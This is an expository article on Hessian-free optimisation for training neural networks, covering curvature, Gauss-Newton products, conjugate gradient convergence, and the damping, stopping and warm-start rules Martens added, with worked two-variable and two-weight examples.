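# Hessian-free optimisation for neural networks, and what its small number of updates shows about quadratic models of training

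## What problem was Hessian-free optimisation meant to solve?

Hessian-free optimisation (HF) is a method for training neural networks that James Martens of the University of Toronto brought into deep learning in 2010. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) argued that deep networks were hard to train mainly because their error surfaces are steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and that the usual methods handle such surfaces badly. Ordinary training changes a network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the error most steeply, and repeats this tens of thousands of times or more. HF uses far more computation on each change. It models how the error curves around the current weights and uses that model to work out a good move, so a whole run may take a few hundred changes.

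### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Training Deep and Recurrent Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever define the loss as the average, over the training set, of a function that measures how badly the network predicts each target. Training means searching for weights w that make the loss L(w) small.

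The gradient, g, is the vector of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the opposite way, from w to w − αg, where α is a step size that the experimenter chooses. Each such change is one update. An exact gradient requires a pass through the whole training set, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small sample, the mini-batch, and updates the weights straight away. In one stage of its work on compressing images, *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) updated the weights after every 100 examples, which makes 600 updates per pass through a training set of 60,000 images.

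A gradient describes the slope at a single point. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction, and the Hessian, H, collects this information for all directions at once. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. Along a direction d of unit length, the curvature is dᵀHd. Gradient and Hessian together give a quadratic model of the loss around the current weights,

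M(p) = L(w) + gᵀp + ½ pᵀHp,

where p is a proposed update. For a small p the model lies close to the true loss L(w + p). For a large p it may be badly wrong.

### A valley in two dimensions

A function of two variables is enough to show why curvature matters:

q(x) = ½(x1² + 100·x2²) − x1 − 100·x2.

Its gradient is (x1 − 1, 100(x2 − 1)), which is zero only at the minimum, (1, 1). Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 and 100, so the surface is a long valley that curves 100 times more sharply across than along. The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 here. Grosse calls a problem well-conditioned when κ is close to 1 and ill-conditioned when κ is much larger (*A Toy Model*, course notes on training dynamics).

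If gradient descent starts at the origin, each coordinate is off by 1. Every step multiplies the error in x1 by 1 − α and the error in x2 by 1 − 100α. If α exceeds 0.02, the second factor is larger than 1 in size and the iterates diverge. The steep direction therefore limits the step size, and with α below 0.02 the error in the shallow direction shrinks by less than 2% per step. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh (2017) shows that the best fixed step size for any such quadratic is 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest curvatures, which shrinks the error by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step.

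For q, the best step size is 2/101, and each step multiplies the error by 99/101, or about 0.98. The first step overshoots the minimum across the valley and hardly moves along it, landing near (0.02, 1.98). The second step lands near (0.04, 0.04), almost back at the start. Gradient descent needs 346 steps to cut the error a thousandfold, and each step would count as one update if q were a network's loss. The number of steps grows in proportion to κ. If the larger curvature were 10,000 instead of 100, gradient descent would need 34,539 steps.

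A slightly smaller step size gives a more misleading picture. With α = 0.01, the first step sets x2 to its optimal value and reduces the height of q above its minimum from 50.5 to 0.49, which is 99% of the possible improvement. Each later step removes only 2% of what remains. Someone watching only the loss would see it drop sharply and then nearly level off, and might well conclude that the descent had reached the minimum. Grosse points out that this is the general pattern on quadratics. The high-curvature directions account for the fast early progress, and the lowest-curvature directions, where progress is slowest, come to dominate the remaining loss.

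Newton's method avoids the compromise by treating each direction separately. Its rule is that the distance to move along a direction is the downhill slope divided by the curvature,

−gᵀd / dᵀHd,

which is the point where the quadratic model stops falling along d and starts to rise. At the origin, the downhill slope of q is 1 along x1 and 100 along x2, and the curvatures are 1 and 100. Both distances come out as 1, so a single step reaches (1, 1), and it would do so for any κ. Martens gives the intuition: where curvature is low, the slope changes slowly, so a downhill direction stays downhill for a long way and is worth following far even if the slope is gentle.

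Much of the difficulty with q comes from the choice of units. If y = 10·x2 replaces x2, the function becomes ½(x1² + y²) − x1 − 10y, its condition number is 1, and plain gradient descent with α = 1 also finishes in one step. Newton's method makes equivalent moves in either set of units. In a network, however, nobody knows the right units in advance, and the steep and shallow directions are mixtures of many weights. The general Newton step, p = −H⁻¹g, rescales the problem by applying the slope-over-curvature rule along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the directions in which the curvatures do not interact.

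This step minimises a quadratic loss exactly, but on a real loss it minimises only the quadratic model, so the method has to build a new model at the new weights and repeat. Where the curvature is nearly zero, the step may go far beyond the region in which the model is accurate, and where the curvature is negative, the model has no minimum.

### Deep networks in 2010

Martens tested Hessian-free optimisation on deep autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The encoder reduces the input to a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to a code of 30 numbers through layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units, and the decoder had the same layer sizes in reverse order.

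Gradient descent from random starting weights performed very poorly on these networks. Hinton and Salakhutdinov reported that their deepest autoencoder, which compressed pictures of curves into six numbers, learned only to output the average of the training images, even after prolonged training. This is under-fitting. The network fails even on its training data, so a lack of examples cannot be the cause.

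Their remedy was layer-by-layer pre-training. The experimenter first trains the bottom layer on its own to capture the structure of the inputs, then trains the next layer on the outputs of the first, and so on up the encoder. Ordinary training of the whole network then starts from the resulting weights. Pre-training worked well, and by 2010 it was the accepted way to train deep networks, though it was much less clear why it worked.

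One common explanation for why deep networks were hard to train was bad local minima. At a bad local minimum, every small move raises the loss, even though lower points exist elsewhere. At a saddle point the gradient is also zero, but the loss still falls in some directions. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues proposed that training from random weights gets stuck in poor solutions, and that pre-training helps by starting the weights near a good local minimum. Their first results on MNIST did not fit this very well. Without pre-training, a classifier with three hidden layers still reached a training error of 0.004%, although its test error was 2.4%, against 1.2% for the best pre-trained network. They suspected that the top layers were memorising the training set regardless of what the lower layers did, so they cut the top hidden layer to 20 units.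 Training error without pre-training then rose to 0.59%, while the networks with unsupervised pre-training stayed at 0%. This is decent evidence that the lower layers were hard to optimise, but it doesn't show why.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues repeated such experiments in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), with up to 400 random starts for each depth. Without pre-training, test error on MNIST rose beyond two hidden layers, the spread between runs widened, and they could not train networks with five hidden layers effectively. They took this to suggest that training a deeper network is more likely to end in a poor "apparent local minimum", their term for a place where SGD makes no further noticeable progress. They conceded that such a place might have a tiny ravine leading down from it that gradient descent could not follow. They concluded that pre-training acts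 as a regulariser, steering training towards solutions that do better on new data. That may be right for their classifiers, but regularisation does not explain why an autoencoder cannot fit its training images.

### Pathological curvature

*Deep Learning via Hessian-free Optimization* (Martens, 2010), the slides of a talk given that June, presents two hypotheses for why deep networks are hard to train. Either bad local minima become more frequent and more severe with depth, or the loss has "pathological curvature". It illustrates the second with the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)², a standard test problem in numerical optimisation. The function has a single minimum, at (1, 1), at the end of a curved valley, and the condition number of its Hessian at that minimum is about 2,500. Gradient descent moves slowly along the valley floor even though there is no other minimum to trap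 it.

In the accompanying paper, Martens describes the pathology as a mixture of very high and very low curvature, since neither does much harm alone. If the only directions that still offer a worthwhile decrease have low curvature, gradient descent can slow until it seems to stop, giving "the false impression of a local minimum". This is the same plateau as in the two-variable example, but in millions of dimensions.

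The paper also shows how a network might produce such directions. Suppose that two units in the same layer, a and b, have nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. The network would work better if they computed different things. Consider the direction that raises one outgoing weight of a and lowers the matching weight of b by the same amount. The slope along it is the difference between two almost equal slopes, so it is close to zero and gradient descent barely moves. The curvature, (Hii − Hij) + (Hjj − Hji), where i and j label the two weights, is also close to zero. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it can move a long way even though the slope is small.

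The argument depends on the curvature being smaller than the slope. If the activations of the two units differ by an amount of order ε, moving along the direction changes the input to the next layer in proportion to ε, so the slope is of order ε and the curvature is of order ε². The Newton distance, which is the slope divided by the curvature, is then of order 1/ε. Halving the difference between the units therefore makes gradient descent move half as far and Newton's method twice as far. If the units are identical, the slope and curvature are both zero and neither method can separate them. Martens acknowledges that HF has this limit too.

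The same reasoning suggests a way to understand the vanishing-gradient problem, in which the error signal shrinks as it travels back from the output, leaving the early layers with tiny gradients. Martens notes that these gradients are a problem because they are small relative to those near the output, and that the second derivatives, which measure curvature, shrink similarly. If so, the ratio of gradient to curvature can stay reasonable in layers where the gradient alone is almost useless.

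These arguments show what could happen in a network, but not how often it does. Martens offered indirect evidence in 2010, when a method that corrects for curvature fitted the autoencoders from random starting weights, without pre-training. This result counts against bad local minima being the main obstacle, but it does not establish that curvature was the only one.

### The size of the matrix

Newton's method seems well suited to pathological curvature, but nobody could apply it directly to a large network. The MNIST autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 8 trillion entries, which would fill about 32 terabytes at four bytes each. Solving exactly for the Newton step takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of weights, here on the order of 10¹⁹ for each update. Grosse, in *Second-Order Optimization*, therefore treats Newton's method as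 an idealised algorithm that practical methods approximate.

The approximation that takes the least computation keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian. For the two similar units, this drops Hij and Hji, so the curvature along the direction that separates them becomes Hii + Hjj, which need not be small. The approximation therefore no longer indicates that the method should move far in that direction. The low curvature comes from the interaction between the weights, so a useful method has to retain that interaction.

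Numerical analysts had worked for decades on truncated Newton methods. These methods use the full curvature matrix without forming it explicitly, and they minimise the quadratic model only partway, typically with the conjugate gradient algorithm. *A survey of truncated-Newton methods* (Nash, 2000) covered two decades of convergence theory and several public software packages, but Martens and Sutskever found little or no use of the approach on neural networks before 2010.

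## How does conjugate gradient find a step without building the curvature matrix?

HF minimises its quadratic model with the conjugate gradient algorithm (CG), which uses the curvature matrix only to multiply it by vectors. Each product has just one entry per weight, so for the MNIST autoencoder it takes up about 11 megabytes. HF therefore needs an efficient way to compute these curvature-vector products, and a modest number of them must be enough to produce a good update.

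### Products with the Hessian

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. The simplest way to estimate it is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and compare:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε.

On the two-variable valley q, the gradient is (−1, −100) at the origin and (−1 + ε, −100) at (ε, 0). The difference divided by ε is (1, 0), which is the first column of the Hessian. This requires computing only one extra gradient. Martens gave it as the basic method in 2010.

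The weakness of the recipe is rounding error. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, pointed out that ε has to be small for the approximation to hold, but that a small ε loses precision twice, first when the computer adds a tiny number to a much larger weight, and again when it subtracts two nearly identical gradients. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if two gradient entries are close to 1 and differ by 0.0001, only about three digits of the difference are accurate.

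Pearlmutter's solution was to take the limit analytically. Let R{f} be the rate at which a quantity f changes as the weights w move along v. Then R{w} = v, and for the gradient g, R{g} = Hv, the product HF needs. R is an ordinary derivative, so it obeys the sum, product and chain rules. A programmer can apply R to every line of the procedure that computes the gradient and get a second procedure that computes Hv exactly, apart from rounding.

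The usual procedure for the gradient is backpropagation. A forward pass computes each layer's activations from the input, and a backward pass then computes the slope of the loss for each quantity, from the output back to the first layer. Suppose a layer receives activations a, forms the sums s = Wa and passes on φ(s), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. If V is the part of v that belongs to the weights W, the forward pass gains two lines,

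R{s} = Va + W·R{a} and R{φ(s)} = φ′(s) ⊙ R{s},

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the backward pass, the slope for the weights is D_W = D_s·aᵀ, where D_s is the slope for the sums, and the product rule gives

R{D_W} = R{D_s}·aᵀ + D_s·R{a}ᵀ.

The other lines follow in the same way.

A network with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is 1, its hidden unit computes a = w1, and its output is z = w2·a. The target is 4, the loss is ½(z − 4)², and both weights are currently 1, so z = 1 and the error z − 4 is −3. Let v = (1, 1), and let R{x} be the rate at which x changes as the weights move along v. In the forward pass, R{a} = 1 and R{z} = 1·a + w2·1 = 2. In the backward pass, the slope for w2 is (z − 4)·a, which changes at the rate 2·1 + (−3)·1 = −1. The slope for w1 is (z − 4)·w2, which changes at the same rate. These two rates give Hv = (−1, −1) without forming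 H.

Computing a Hessian-vector product, Hv, takes about as much computation as a gradient. Pearlmutter credited Paul Werbos and Martin Møller with finding the same algorithm independently, and showed that the technique also works for recurrent networks and Boltzmann machines. Current software automates it. Backpropagation is reverse-mode differentiation, which carries derivatives from outputs back to inputs, while Pearlmutter's R operator is forward-mode differentiation, which carries them from inputs to outputs. In *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse computes Hv in one line of code by applying forward mode to a reverse-mode gradient. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this combination and the three other ways of pairing the two modes. *Rod Flow* (2026), which models gradient descent in continuous time, uses forward-over-reverse products that each take roughly twice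 as much computation as one gradient.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

In the two-weight network, the curvature along v is vᵀHv = −2. If both weights increase by t, the quadratic model of the loss is 4.5 − 6t − t², which falls without limit as t grows, so CG has no minimum to find. The real loss does have a minimum, at t = 1, where the output is exactly 4.

HF therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. To derive it, take one training case and write its loss as L(z), where z is the vector of network outputs. Let J be the Jacobian of the network, the matrix whose entry in row k and column j is the rate at which output k changes with weight j. By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀ∇L, where ∇L holds the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. Differentiating once more gives two terms, because both Jᵀ and ∇L depend on the weights:

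H = JᵀH_L J + Σ_k [∇L]_k H_k.

Here H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and H_k is the Hessian of output k with respect to the weights. The first term reflects the curvature of the loss function. The second reflects the curvature of the network itself, and it is the only place where the network's second derivatives appear. Dropping it leaves

G = JᵀH_L J,

averaged over the training cases. Martens and Sutskever show that G is also the exact Hessian of a simpler problem, in which a linear approximation, z + Jp, replaces the network and the loss function stays as it was.

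The curvature of G along any direction v is (Jv)ᵀH_L(Jv), which is the curvature of the loss function along Jv, the direction in which the outputs move when the weights move along v. If the loss is convex in the outputs, meaning that it never curves downwards, this curvature cannot be negative. For squared error, H_L is the identity matrix and the curvature is the squared length of Jv. For a classifier that applies softmax to its outputs to get probabilities ŷ and uses cross-entropy loss, H_L is diag(ŷ) − ŷŷᵀ, which has no negative curvature either.

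In the two-weight network, J = (1, 1), so every entry of G is 1. H has the same diagonal, but its off-diagonal entries are −2 because the term that G drops adds the error, −3, to each. Along (1, 1), the curvature is 4 under G, compared with −2 under H. The model becomes 4.5 − 6t + 2t², with a minimum at t = 1.5. Moving there raises the output to 6.25, well past the target, though the loss falls from 4.5 to about 2.5. With G the model has a minimum, but that minimum can still lie outside the region where the model is accurate. Along (1, −1), the curvature under G is zero, since this direction leaves the output unchanged to first order. HF handles both problems by adding a damping term λ to the curvature in every direction.

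How much the dropped term matters depends on how well the network fits its training data. Grosse notes that the term vanishes when the network minimises the loss on each training case separately, because every slope in ∇L is then zero. If the network is too small to fit its data, G remains an approximation even at the best possible weights. This presumably applies to the MNIST autoencoder, which cannot compress every image into 30 numbers without losing detail.

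G also depends on where the network ends and the loss function begins. Martens and Sutskever advise putting as much of the computation as possible in the loss function, so the softmax is grouped with the cross-entropy and the network's outputs are the softmax's inputs. But the loss ½‖y − tanh(z)‖² is not convex in z, so in that case they suggest treating the tanh as part of the network.

Multiplying by G requires none of the three matrices in full. Numerical analysts already knew how to do this for squared error, and Schraudolph (2002), in *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent*, extended the technique to other losses. It has three stages:

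1. Compute Jv with the forward pass of Pearlmutter's method, since Jv is R{z}.
2. Multiply the result by H_L, which is easy because H_L has only as many rows as the network has outputs.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ with an ordinary backward pass, starting from the vector of stage 2 where backpropagation would start from ∇L.

For the two-weight network and v = (1, 1), the first stage gives 2, the second leaves it at 2, and the third gives (2, 2). Pearlmutter's full procedure gave (−1, −1), and the difference of −3 in each entry is the contribution of the dropped term. No stage uses the second derivative of φ. Grosse counts this as a practical advantage because many networks use the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so it does not capture the change in slope at zero.

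### Conjugate gradient, line by line

Hestenes and Stiefel (1952), in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems*, introduced CG as a way to solve n linear equations in n unknowns in n steps. If A is symmetric and has positive curvature in every direction, solving Ax = b is the same task as minimising

q(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx,

because the gradient of q is Ax − b. In HF, x is the proposed update p, A is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, and b is the negative gradient, −g.

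CG keeps track of the current point x, the residual r = Ax − b, which is the gradient of q at that point, and a search direction d. From x0 = 0 it sets r0 = −b and d0 = −r0. Each CG step then consists of six lines:

1. Compute the product Ad_i.
2. α_i = r_iᵀr_i / d_iᵀAd_i
3. x_{i+1} = x_i + α_i d_i
4. r_{i+1} = r_i + α_i Ad_i
5. β_{i+1} = r_{i+1}ᵀr_{i+1} / r_iᵀr_i
6. d_{i+1} = −r_{i+1} + β_{i+1} d_i

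Only line 1 involves the matrix. Line 2 applies Newton's rule, slope divided by curvature, to the single direction d_i, so line 3 moves exactly to the lowest point along that direction. Line 4 reuses the product from line 1 to update the residual. Lines 5 and 6 set the next direction to the steepest downhill direction plus part of the previous direction.

The correction makes the directions conjugate. Two directions d and d′ are conjugate with respect to A if dᵀAd′ = 0. Moving a distance α along d changes the slope along d′ by α·d′ᵀAd, which is zero if they are conjugate. Once CG has minimised q along one direction, q therefore stays minimised along it as CG moves along the others. With n variables there can be at most n such directions, so n steps are enough to minimise q.

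The eigenvectors of A are also conjugate directions, but computing them takes too much work for a large matrix. Any set of independent directions can be made conjugate by correcting each one against all the earlier ones, but that requires storing every direction. CG avoids this storage because each new residual is already conjugate to every direction except the last, so it needs only one correction. In a 1994 tutorial that explains CG geometrically, Shewchuk attributes the algorithm's importance to this saving. CG stores only x, r, d and Ad, which take about 45 megabytes for the autoencoder.

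For the valley q, A is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, and b = (1, 100). The first direction, d0 = (1, 100), is the direction of steepest descent. The squared length of the residual is 10,001 and the curvature term d0ᵀAd0 is 1,000,001, so α0 is just over 0.01 and the first step lands near (0.01, 1.00). This step nearly reaches the minimum in the high-curvature direction but hardly moves along the valley.

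The first step brings x2 almost exactly to its optimum, and the downhill direction is then about (0.99, −0.0099). A second step of steepest descent along it would end near (0.99, 0.99), leaving x2 off by 1%. CG instead adds β1 = 0.000098 times the old direction, which changes the new one to about (0.9901, −0.0001). This small change makes the two directions conjugate. The best distance along the new direction is 0.9999, and the second step lands on (1, 1).

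### The best point for a given number of products

CG starts from zero. Its first step reaches a multiple of r0, its second a combination of r0 and Ar0, and its i-th a combination of r0, Ar0, …, A^{i−1}r0. The set of all combinations of these i vectors is the Krylov subspace of order i. After i steps, CG has found the lowest point of q in this entire subspace, although it searches along only one line at a time. For the valley, the first subspace is the line through the origin and (1, 100). The second also contains (1, 10,000), so it covers the whole plane, and the second step must reach the minimum.

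This property makes CG hard to improve on. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, also builds its points from past points and gradients, and on a quadratic these points all lie in the same Krylov subspace. Grosse concludes that no method can reach a lower value than CG with the same number of matrix-vector products unless it has other information about A. Martens and Sutskever add that CG does essentially no better than accelerated gradient descent on some quadratics, but on others it finishes in a few steps while the accelerated method takes far longer.

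The guarantee holds for a fixed quadratic, and a network's loss is not one. Nonlinear CG works directly on the loss, replacing line 2 with a search along the direction and computing a fresh gradient at each point. Because the curvature changes from point to point, the directions soon stop being conjugate. Martens argues that holding the quadratic fixed for a whole CG run suits pathological curvature better, because the early steps deal with the steep directions and leave later steps free to find shallow ones. Nonlinear CG keeps meeting new steep directions as it moves.

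### How quickly the error falls

In the worst case, CG needs as many steps as there are weights, which would mean 2.8 million matrix-vector products for one update of the autoencoder. HF is practical only because CG usually makes most of its progress in far fewer steps, and a formula shows when this happens.

Because x_i lies in the Krylov subspace, it equals x0 + s(A)r0 for some polynomial s of degree i − 1. If x* is the minimum, then r0 = A(x0 − x*), so the error after i steps is

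x_i − x* = m(A)(x0 − x*), where m(z) = 1 + z·s(z).

Here m is a polynomial of degree i that equals 1 at z = 0. Along an eigenvector of A with curvature λ_j, CG has multiplied the starting error by the number m(λ_j). Martens and Sutskever use this to write the remaining height above the minimum as

q(x_i) − q(x*) = Σ_j ω_j m(λ_j)².

The weight ω_j is the most that q can fall along eigenvector j, which is half the squared slope divided by the curvature. CG finds the polynomial that minimises this weighted sum.

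For the valley, the weights are 0.5 along x1 and 50 along x2. After one step, the polynomial is m(z) = 1 − z/99.99, which is 0.99 at the shallow curvature of 1 and almost zero at the steep curvature of 100. The remaining height is 0.49. After two steps, the polynomial is (1 − z)(1 − z/100), which is zero at both curvatures.

Any such polynomial is a product of factors (1 − z/ν), and each step allows one more root ν. The form of these factors explains why CG reduces the steep terms first. Suppose both directions of the valley had the same weight. A single root near 100 almost removes the steep term and slightly reduces the shallow one. A single root at 1 removes the shallow term, but the factor at 100 is 1 − 100 = −99, and its square multiplies the steep term by 9,801. A root among the low curvatures therefore helps only once other roots keep the polynomial small at the high ones. So a CG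 run that stops early has made the least progress along the shallow directions, which were the reason for using second-order information.

Clusters help for a related reason. One root in the middle of a tight group of curvatures makes m small across the whole group, so r clusters take about r steps. *Conjugate Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimisation, illustrates this with a 14-row matrix that has single eigenvalues at 140 and 120, ten very close to 10, and the rest between 0.95 and 1.05. The error had dropped significantly after four steps, and CG had found the solution to good accuracy after six. The chapter also gives a bound for matrices with a few very large eigenvalues and a tight group of small ones. CG takes roughly one step for each large eigenvalue, and one more step then reduces the error to about the spread of the small group.

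If the curvatures fill the whole range from smallest to largest, there are no gaps to exploit, and the condition number κ sets the pace. The standard bound is

‖x_i − x*‖_A ≤ 2·[(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]^i · ‖x0 − x*‖_A,

where ‖e‖_A, the square root of eᵀAe, measures the error with more weight on steep directions. For gradient descent, κ stands in place of √κ. With κ = 100, the bound guarantees a thousandfold cut in the error after 38 CG steps, against 346 steps of gradient descent. With κ = 10,000, the numbers are about 380 and 34,539.

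The square root arises because conjugate gradient can spread out the roots of its polynomial. If the range of curvatures is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the point z = 0, where m must equal 1, lies just outside the range, at a distance of about 2/κ. A good polynomial stays small inside the range and climbs as steeply as possible outside it. Gradient descent with a fixed step size puts all its roots in the same place, so its rescaled polynomial has the shape of t^i, whose slope at the end of the range is i. For this polynomial to climb appreciably over so short a distance, i must be of the order of κ. The best choice, which Shewchuk uses to derive the bound, is a Chebyshev polynomial. It oscillates between −1 and 1 inside the range and has slope i² at the end, so i only has to be of the order of √κ.

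The bound is often much higher than the number of steps CG needs. For the valley, the bound is 38 steps, but CG takes two because there are only two curvatures. So κ alone is a poor guide to how many CG steps a network update needs.

### Rounding error

This theory assumes exact arithmetic, but CG is unusually sensitive to rounding. Martens and Sutskever warn that after only 5 to 10 steps, the computed points can differ significantly from those exact arithmetic would give, even on a high-precision machine. The directions gradually lose conjugacy, so CG has to repeat work. Shewchuk reports that this led mathematicians to discard the algorithm in the 1960s. Interest returned in the 1970s, when people began to treat CG as an iterative method and stop it early.

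Rounding error usually delays CG's convergence. In one test in *On the Convergence Rate of Variants of the Conjugate Gradient Algorithm* (2019), exact arithmetic would have given the solution after 48 steps, but every version run in ordinary arithmetic took about 100 to reach its best accuracy. *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples* (2022) finds the delay most severe when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, which is also when CG should be fast in theory. In ordinary arithmetic, CG behaves as though each eigenvalue were a tight cluster, so its polynomial may need several roots for a large outlier instead of one. Grosse describes the Hessians of networks in training as having some large positive eigenvalues and a great many at zero, so the problem may well arise there.

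Lower precision can make the delay worse. *Forward and backward error bounds for a mixed precision preconditioned conjugate gradient* (2025) reports this effect from reducing the precision of the preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the problem to speed up CG. Deep learning software uses 32-bit numbers by default, but Grosse recommends 64-bit numbers, at least for debugging. HF can probably tolerate more error than most uses of CG, since it needs only a good update, not the exact minimum of its model.

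### The bare loop

With products and CG in place, the basic method is short. Starting from some initial weights w, HF repeats five lines:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at w.
2. Set the damping λ.
3. Define the product Av = Gv + λv.
4. Run CG on A and b = −g for a limited number of steps, and call the result p.
5. Replace w with w + p.

Martens's original outline uses H in line 3, but he explains in the same paper why he preferred G. Lines 1 to 4 do not change the weights, so each pass through the loop counts as one update, even though line 4 may compute hundreds of curvature-vector products.

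## What had to be added before the method worked on neural networks?

The basic loop resembles what numerical software already offered in 2010, but Martens reported that such off-the-shelf versions "simply don't work for neural network training", or are at least far too slow. One of his changes was to replace the Hessian with G, which gave much better updates on every problem he tried, even where the Hessian had no negative curvature. Matrix-vector products with G also ran nearly twice as fast as products with the Hessian and used about half the memory. Most of the other changes were needed because the quadratic model is reliable only near the current weights, or because there is time for only a few hundred CG steps per update.

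### Damping

HF damps its updates by replacing G with G + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is positive. This adds a penalty of ½λ‖p‖² to the quadratic model. Along an eigenvector of G with curvature c, the curvature rises to c + λ, which multiplies the step to the model's minimum by c/(c + λ).

Damping with λ = 1 changes the curvatures of the valley q from 1 and 100 to 2 and 101, and moves the minimum from (1, 1) to about (0.50, 0.99). This halves the move along the valley but shortens the move across it by only 1%. Shortening the long moves along flat directions is usually right, because they are the most likely to end where the model is wrong. Grosse notes that the undamped rule can multiply the gradient by any factor along a flat direction, while the damped rule multiplies it by at most 1/λ. Damping also makes the problem easier for CG, because it lowers the condition number from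 100 to 50.5.

Too much damping removes the method's advantage over gradient descent, because it shrinks the moves along shallow directions first. With λ = 100, the update on q is about (0.01, 0.50), and as λ grows further, the update approaches −g/λ, a short step of gradient descent.

Damping also makes the update depend on how the parameters are scaled, which Newton's method avoids. If y = 10·x2 replaces x2, both curvatures equal 1, so λ = 1 halves both moves and the update in the original coordinates is (0.50, 0.50). Martens and Sutskever consider the plain penalty adequate for networks in their standard form, because the weights then operate on very roughly similar scales. An alternative is to scale the penalty on each weight by the corresponding diagonal entry of the curvature matrix. But the diagonal can badly overstate the curvature along a direction that mixes several weights, as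 it does for two similar units, and the penalty then restricts the update too much.

### Adjusting the damping

No single λ suits a whole run. Doubling the loss doubles every curvature, so λ would have to double too, and the scale of G changes constantly during training. The region in which the model is accurate also grows and shrinks. HF therefore adjusts λ after each update, using the reduction ratio

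ρ = [L(w + p) − L(w)] / [M(p) − M(0)],

which is the actual change in the loss divided by the change that the model predicted. Here M is the undamped model, without the penalty. Some texts, including Grosse's notes, use the damped model instead. If ρ is close to 1, the model was accurate and the next update can be bolder. If ρ is small or negative, the update went too far. Martens adapted a rule from the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a classical method for least-squares problems:

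- If ρ is below 1/4, multiply λ by 3/2.
- If ρ is above 3/4, multiply λ by 2/3.
- Otherwise, leave λ unchanged.

In the two-weight network, the model predicts that the undamped update will reduce the loss from 4.5 to zero, but the loss falls only to about 2.5, so ρ is 0.44. With λ = 1, both weights increase by 1 and the output matches the target. The undamped model predicts that this update will reduce the loss by 4, but the loss falls by 4.5, so ρ is 1.125 and the rule cuts λ to 2/3. The damped model predicts a fall of 3, which would make ρ 1.5. Grosse shows that the ratio calculated with the damped model approaches 2 when λ is very large. Martens and Sutskever found that the two versions gave similar results, though the damped version led to slightly lower values of λ.

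The factors are mild but they compound: ten accurate predictions in a row reduce λ about 58-fold.

Numerical analysts often limit the update more directly, by minimising the model inside a ball of fixed radius, called a trust region. Martens found that methods for converting a radius into the matching λ took too much computation. The Steihaug-Toint method takes less, because it just runs CG until the solution leaves the ball, and it achieves at least half of the best reduction in the model possible there. But it only works if CG starts from zero, and HF gains a great deal by starting elsewhere.

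### When to stop CG

Most implementations stopped CG when the residual, r = Ax − b, was short enough. One popular test required it to be at most half as long as the gradient, and shorter still when the gradient was small. Martens objected that CG minimises the quadratic, not the length of the residual, which typically fluctuates wildly and shrinks towards zero only near the end of a run.

In the valley example, the points (0, 1) and (1, 1.1) both lie 0.5 above the minimum of q, but the residual has length 1 at the first and 10 at the second, because it multiplies each error by the curvature. At the origin its length is about 100, so the popular test would stop CG once it fell below 50. The first CG step reduces it to about 1, so CG would stop near (0.01, 1.00), having covered 1% of the distance along the valley.

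HF instead checks whether the quadratic is still falling. Let q_i be its value after i CG steps, measured so that making no update gives zero. CG stops at step i if i > k, q_i < 0 and

(q_i − q_{i−k}) / q_i < kε,

with k = max(10, 0.1i) and ε = 0.0005. During the first 100 steps, this means that CG stops when the last ten steps have contributed less than 0.5% of the total reduction so far. The rule looks back over at least ten steps because progress from one step to the next is uneven. The check takes almost no computation, since q_i = ½(r_i − b)ᵀx_i and CG already has both vectors.

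Early in training λ is large, which makes the quadratic easy to minimise, so CG stops after a few steps. As λ falls, the shallow directions matter again and CG runs for longer. Martens also capped each run at 250 steps. Martens and Sutskever report that, on an autoencoder for pictures of curves, CG consistently reached the cap after the first 100 or so updates.

He also tried stopping CG as soon as the actual loss began to rise. Training was faster at first but consistently ended with worse results, perhaps because short runs pursue fewer of the low-curvature directions. A stopping rule based on the loss can also interfere with the rule for λ. The point where CG stops affects ρ, ρ determines the next λ, and λ affects where the next run stops. Martens and Sutskever warn that λ and the run length can shrink to zero or creep upwards together.

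### Where to start CG

The standard starting point for CG is zero, which corresponds to no update. HF starts from the solution of the previous CG run, and Martens reported that this change improved performance by an order of magnitude. The gradient and curvature at the new weights resemble those at the old ones, so the old solution should be a reasonable guess.

The previous CG solution can be a good starting point for the next run even when it gives a poor value of the quadratic, as it often does. In the valley example, q is 149.5 at (1, 3) and zero at the origin, but CG reaches the minimum in one step from (1, 3) and two from the origin, because the only error at (1, 3) is in the steep direction. Martens suggests that old solutions tend to be wrong in the same way. Steep directions change quickly between updates, but CG also corrects them quickly. Shallow directions are more stable, so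 the progress that one run makes along them carries over to the next.

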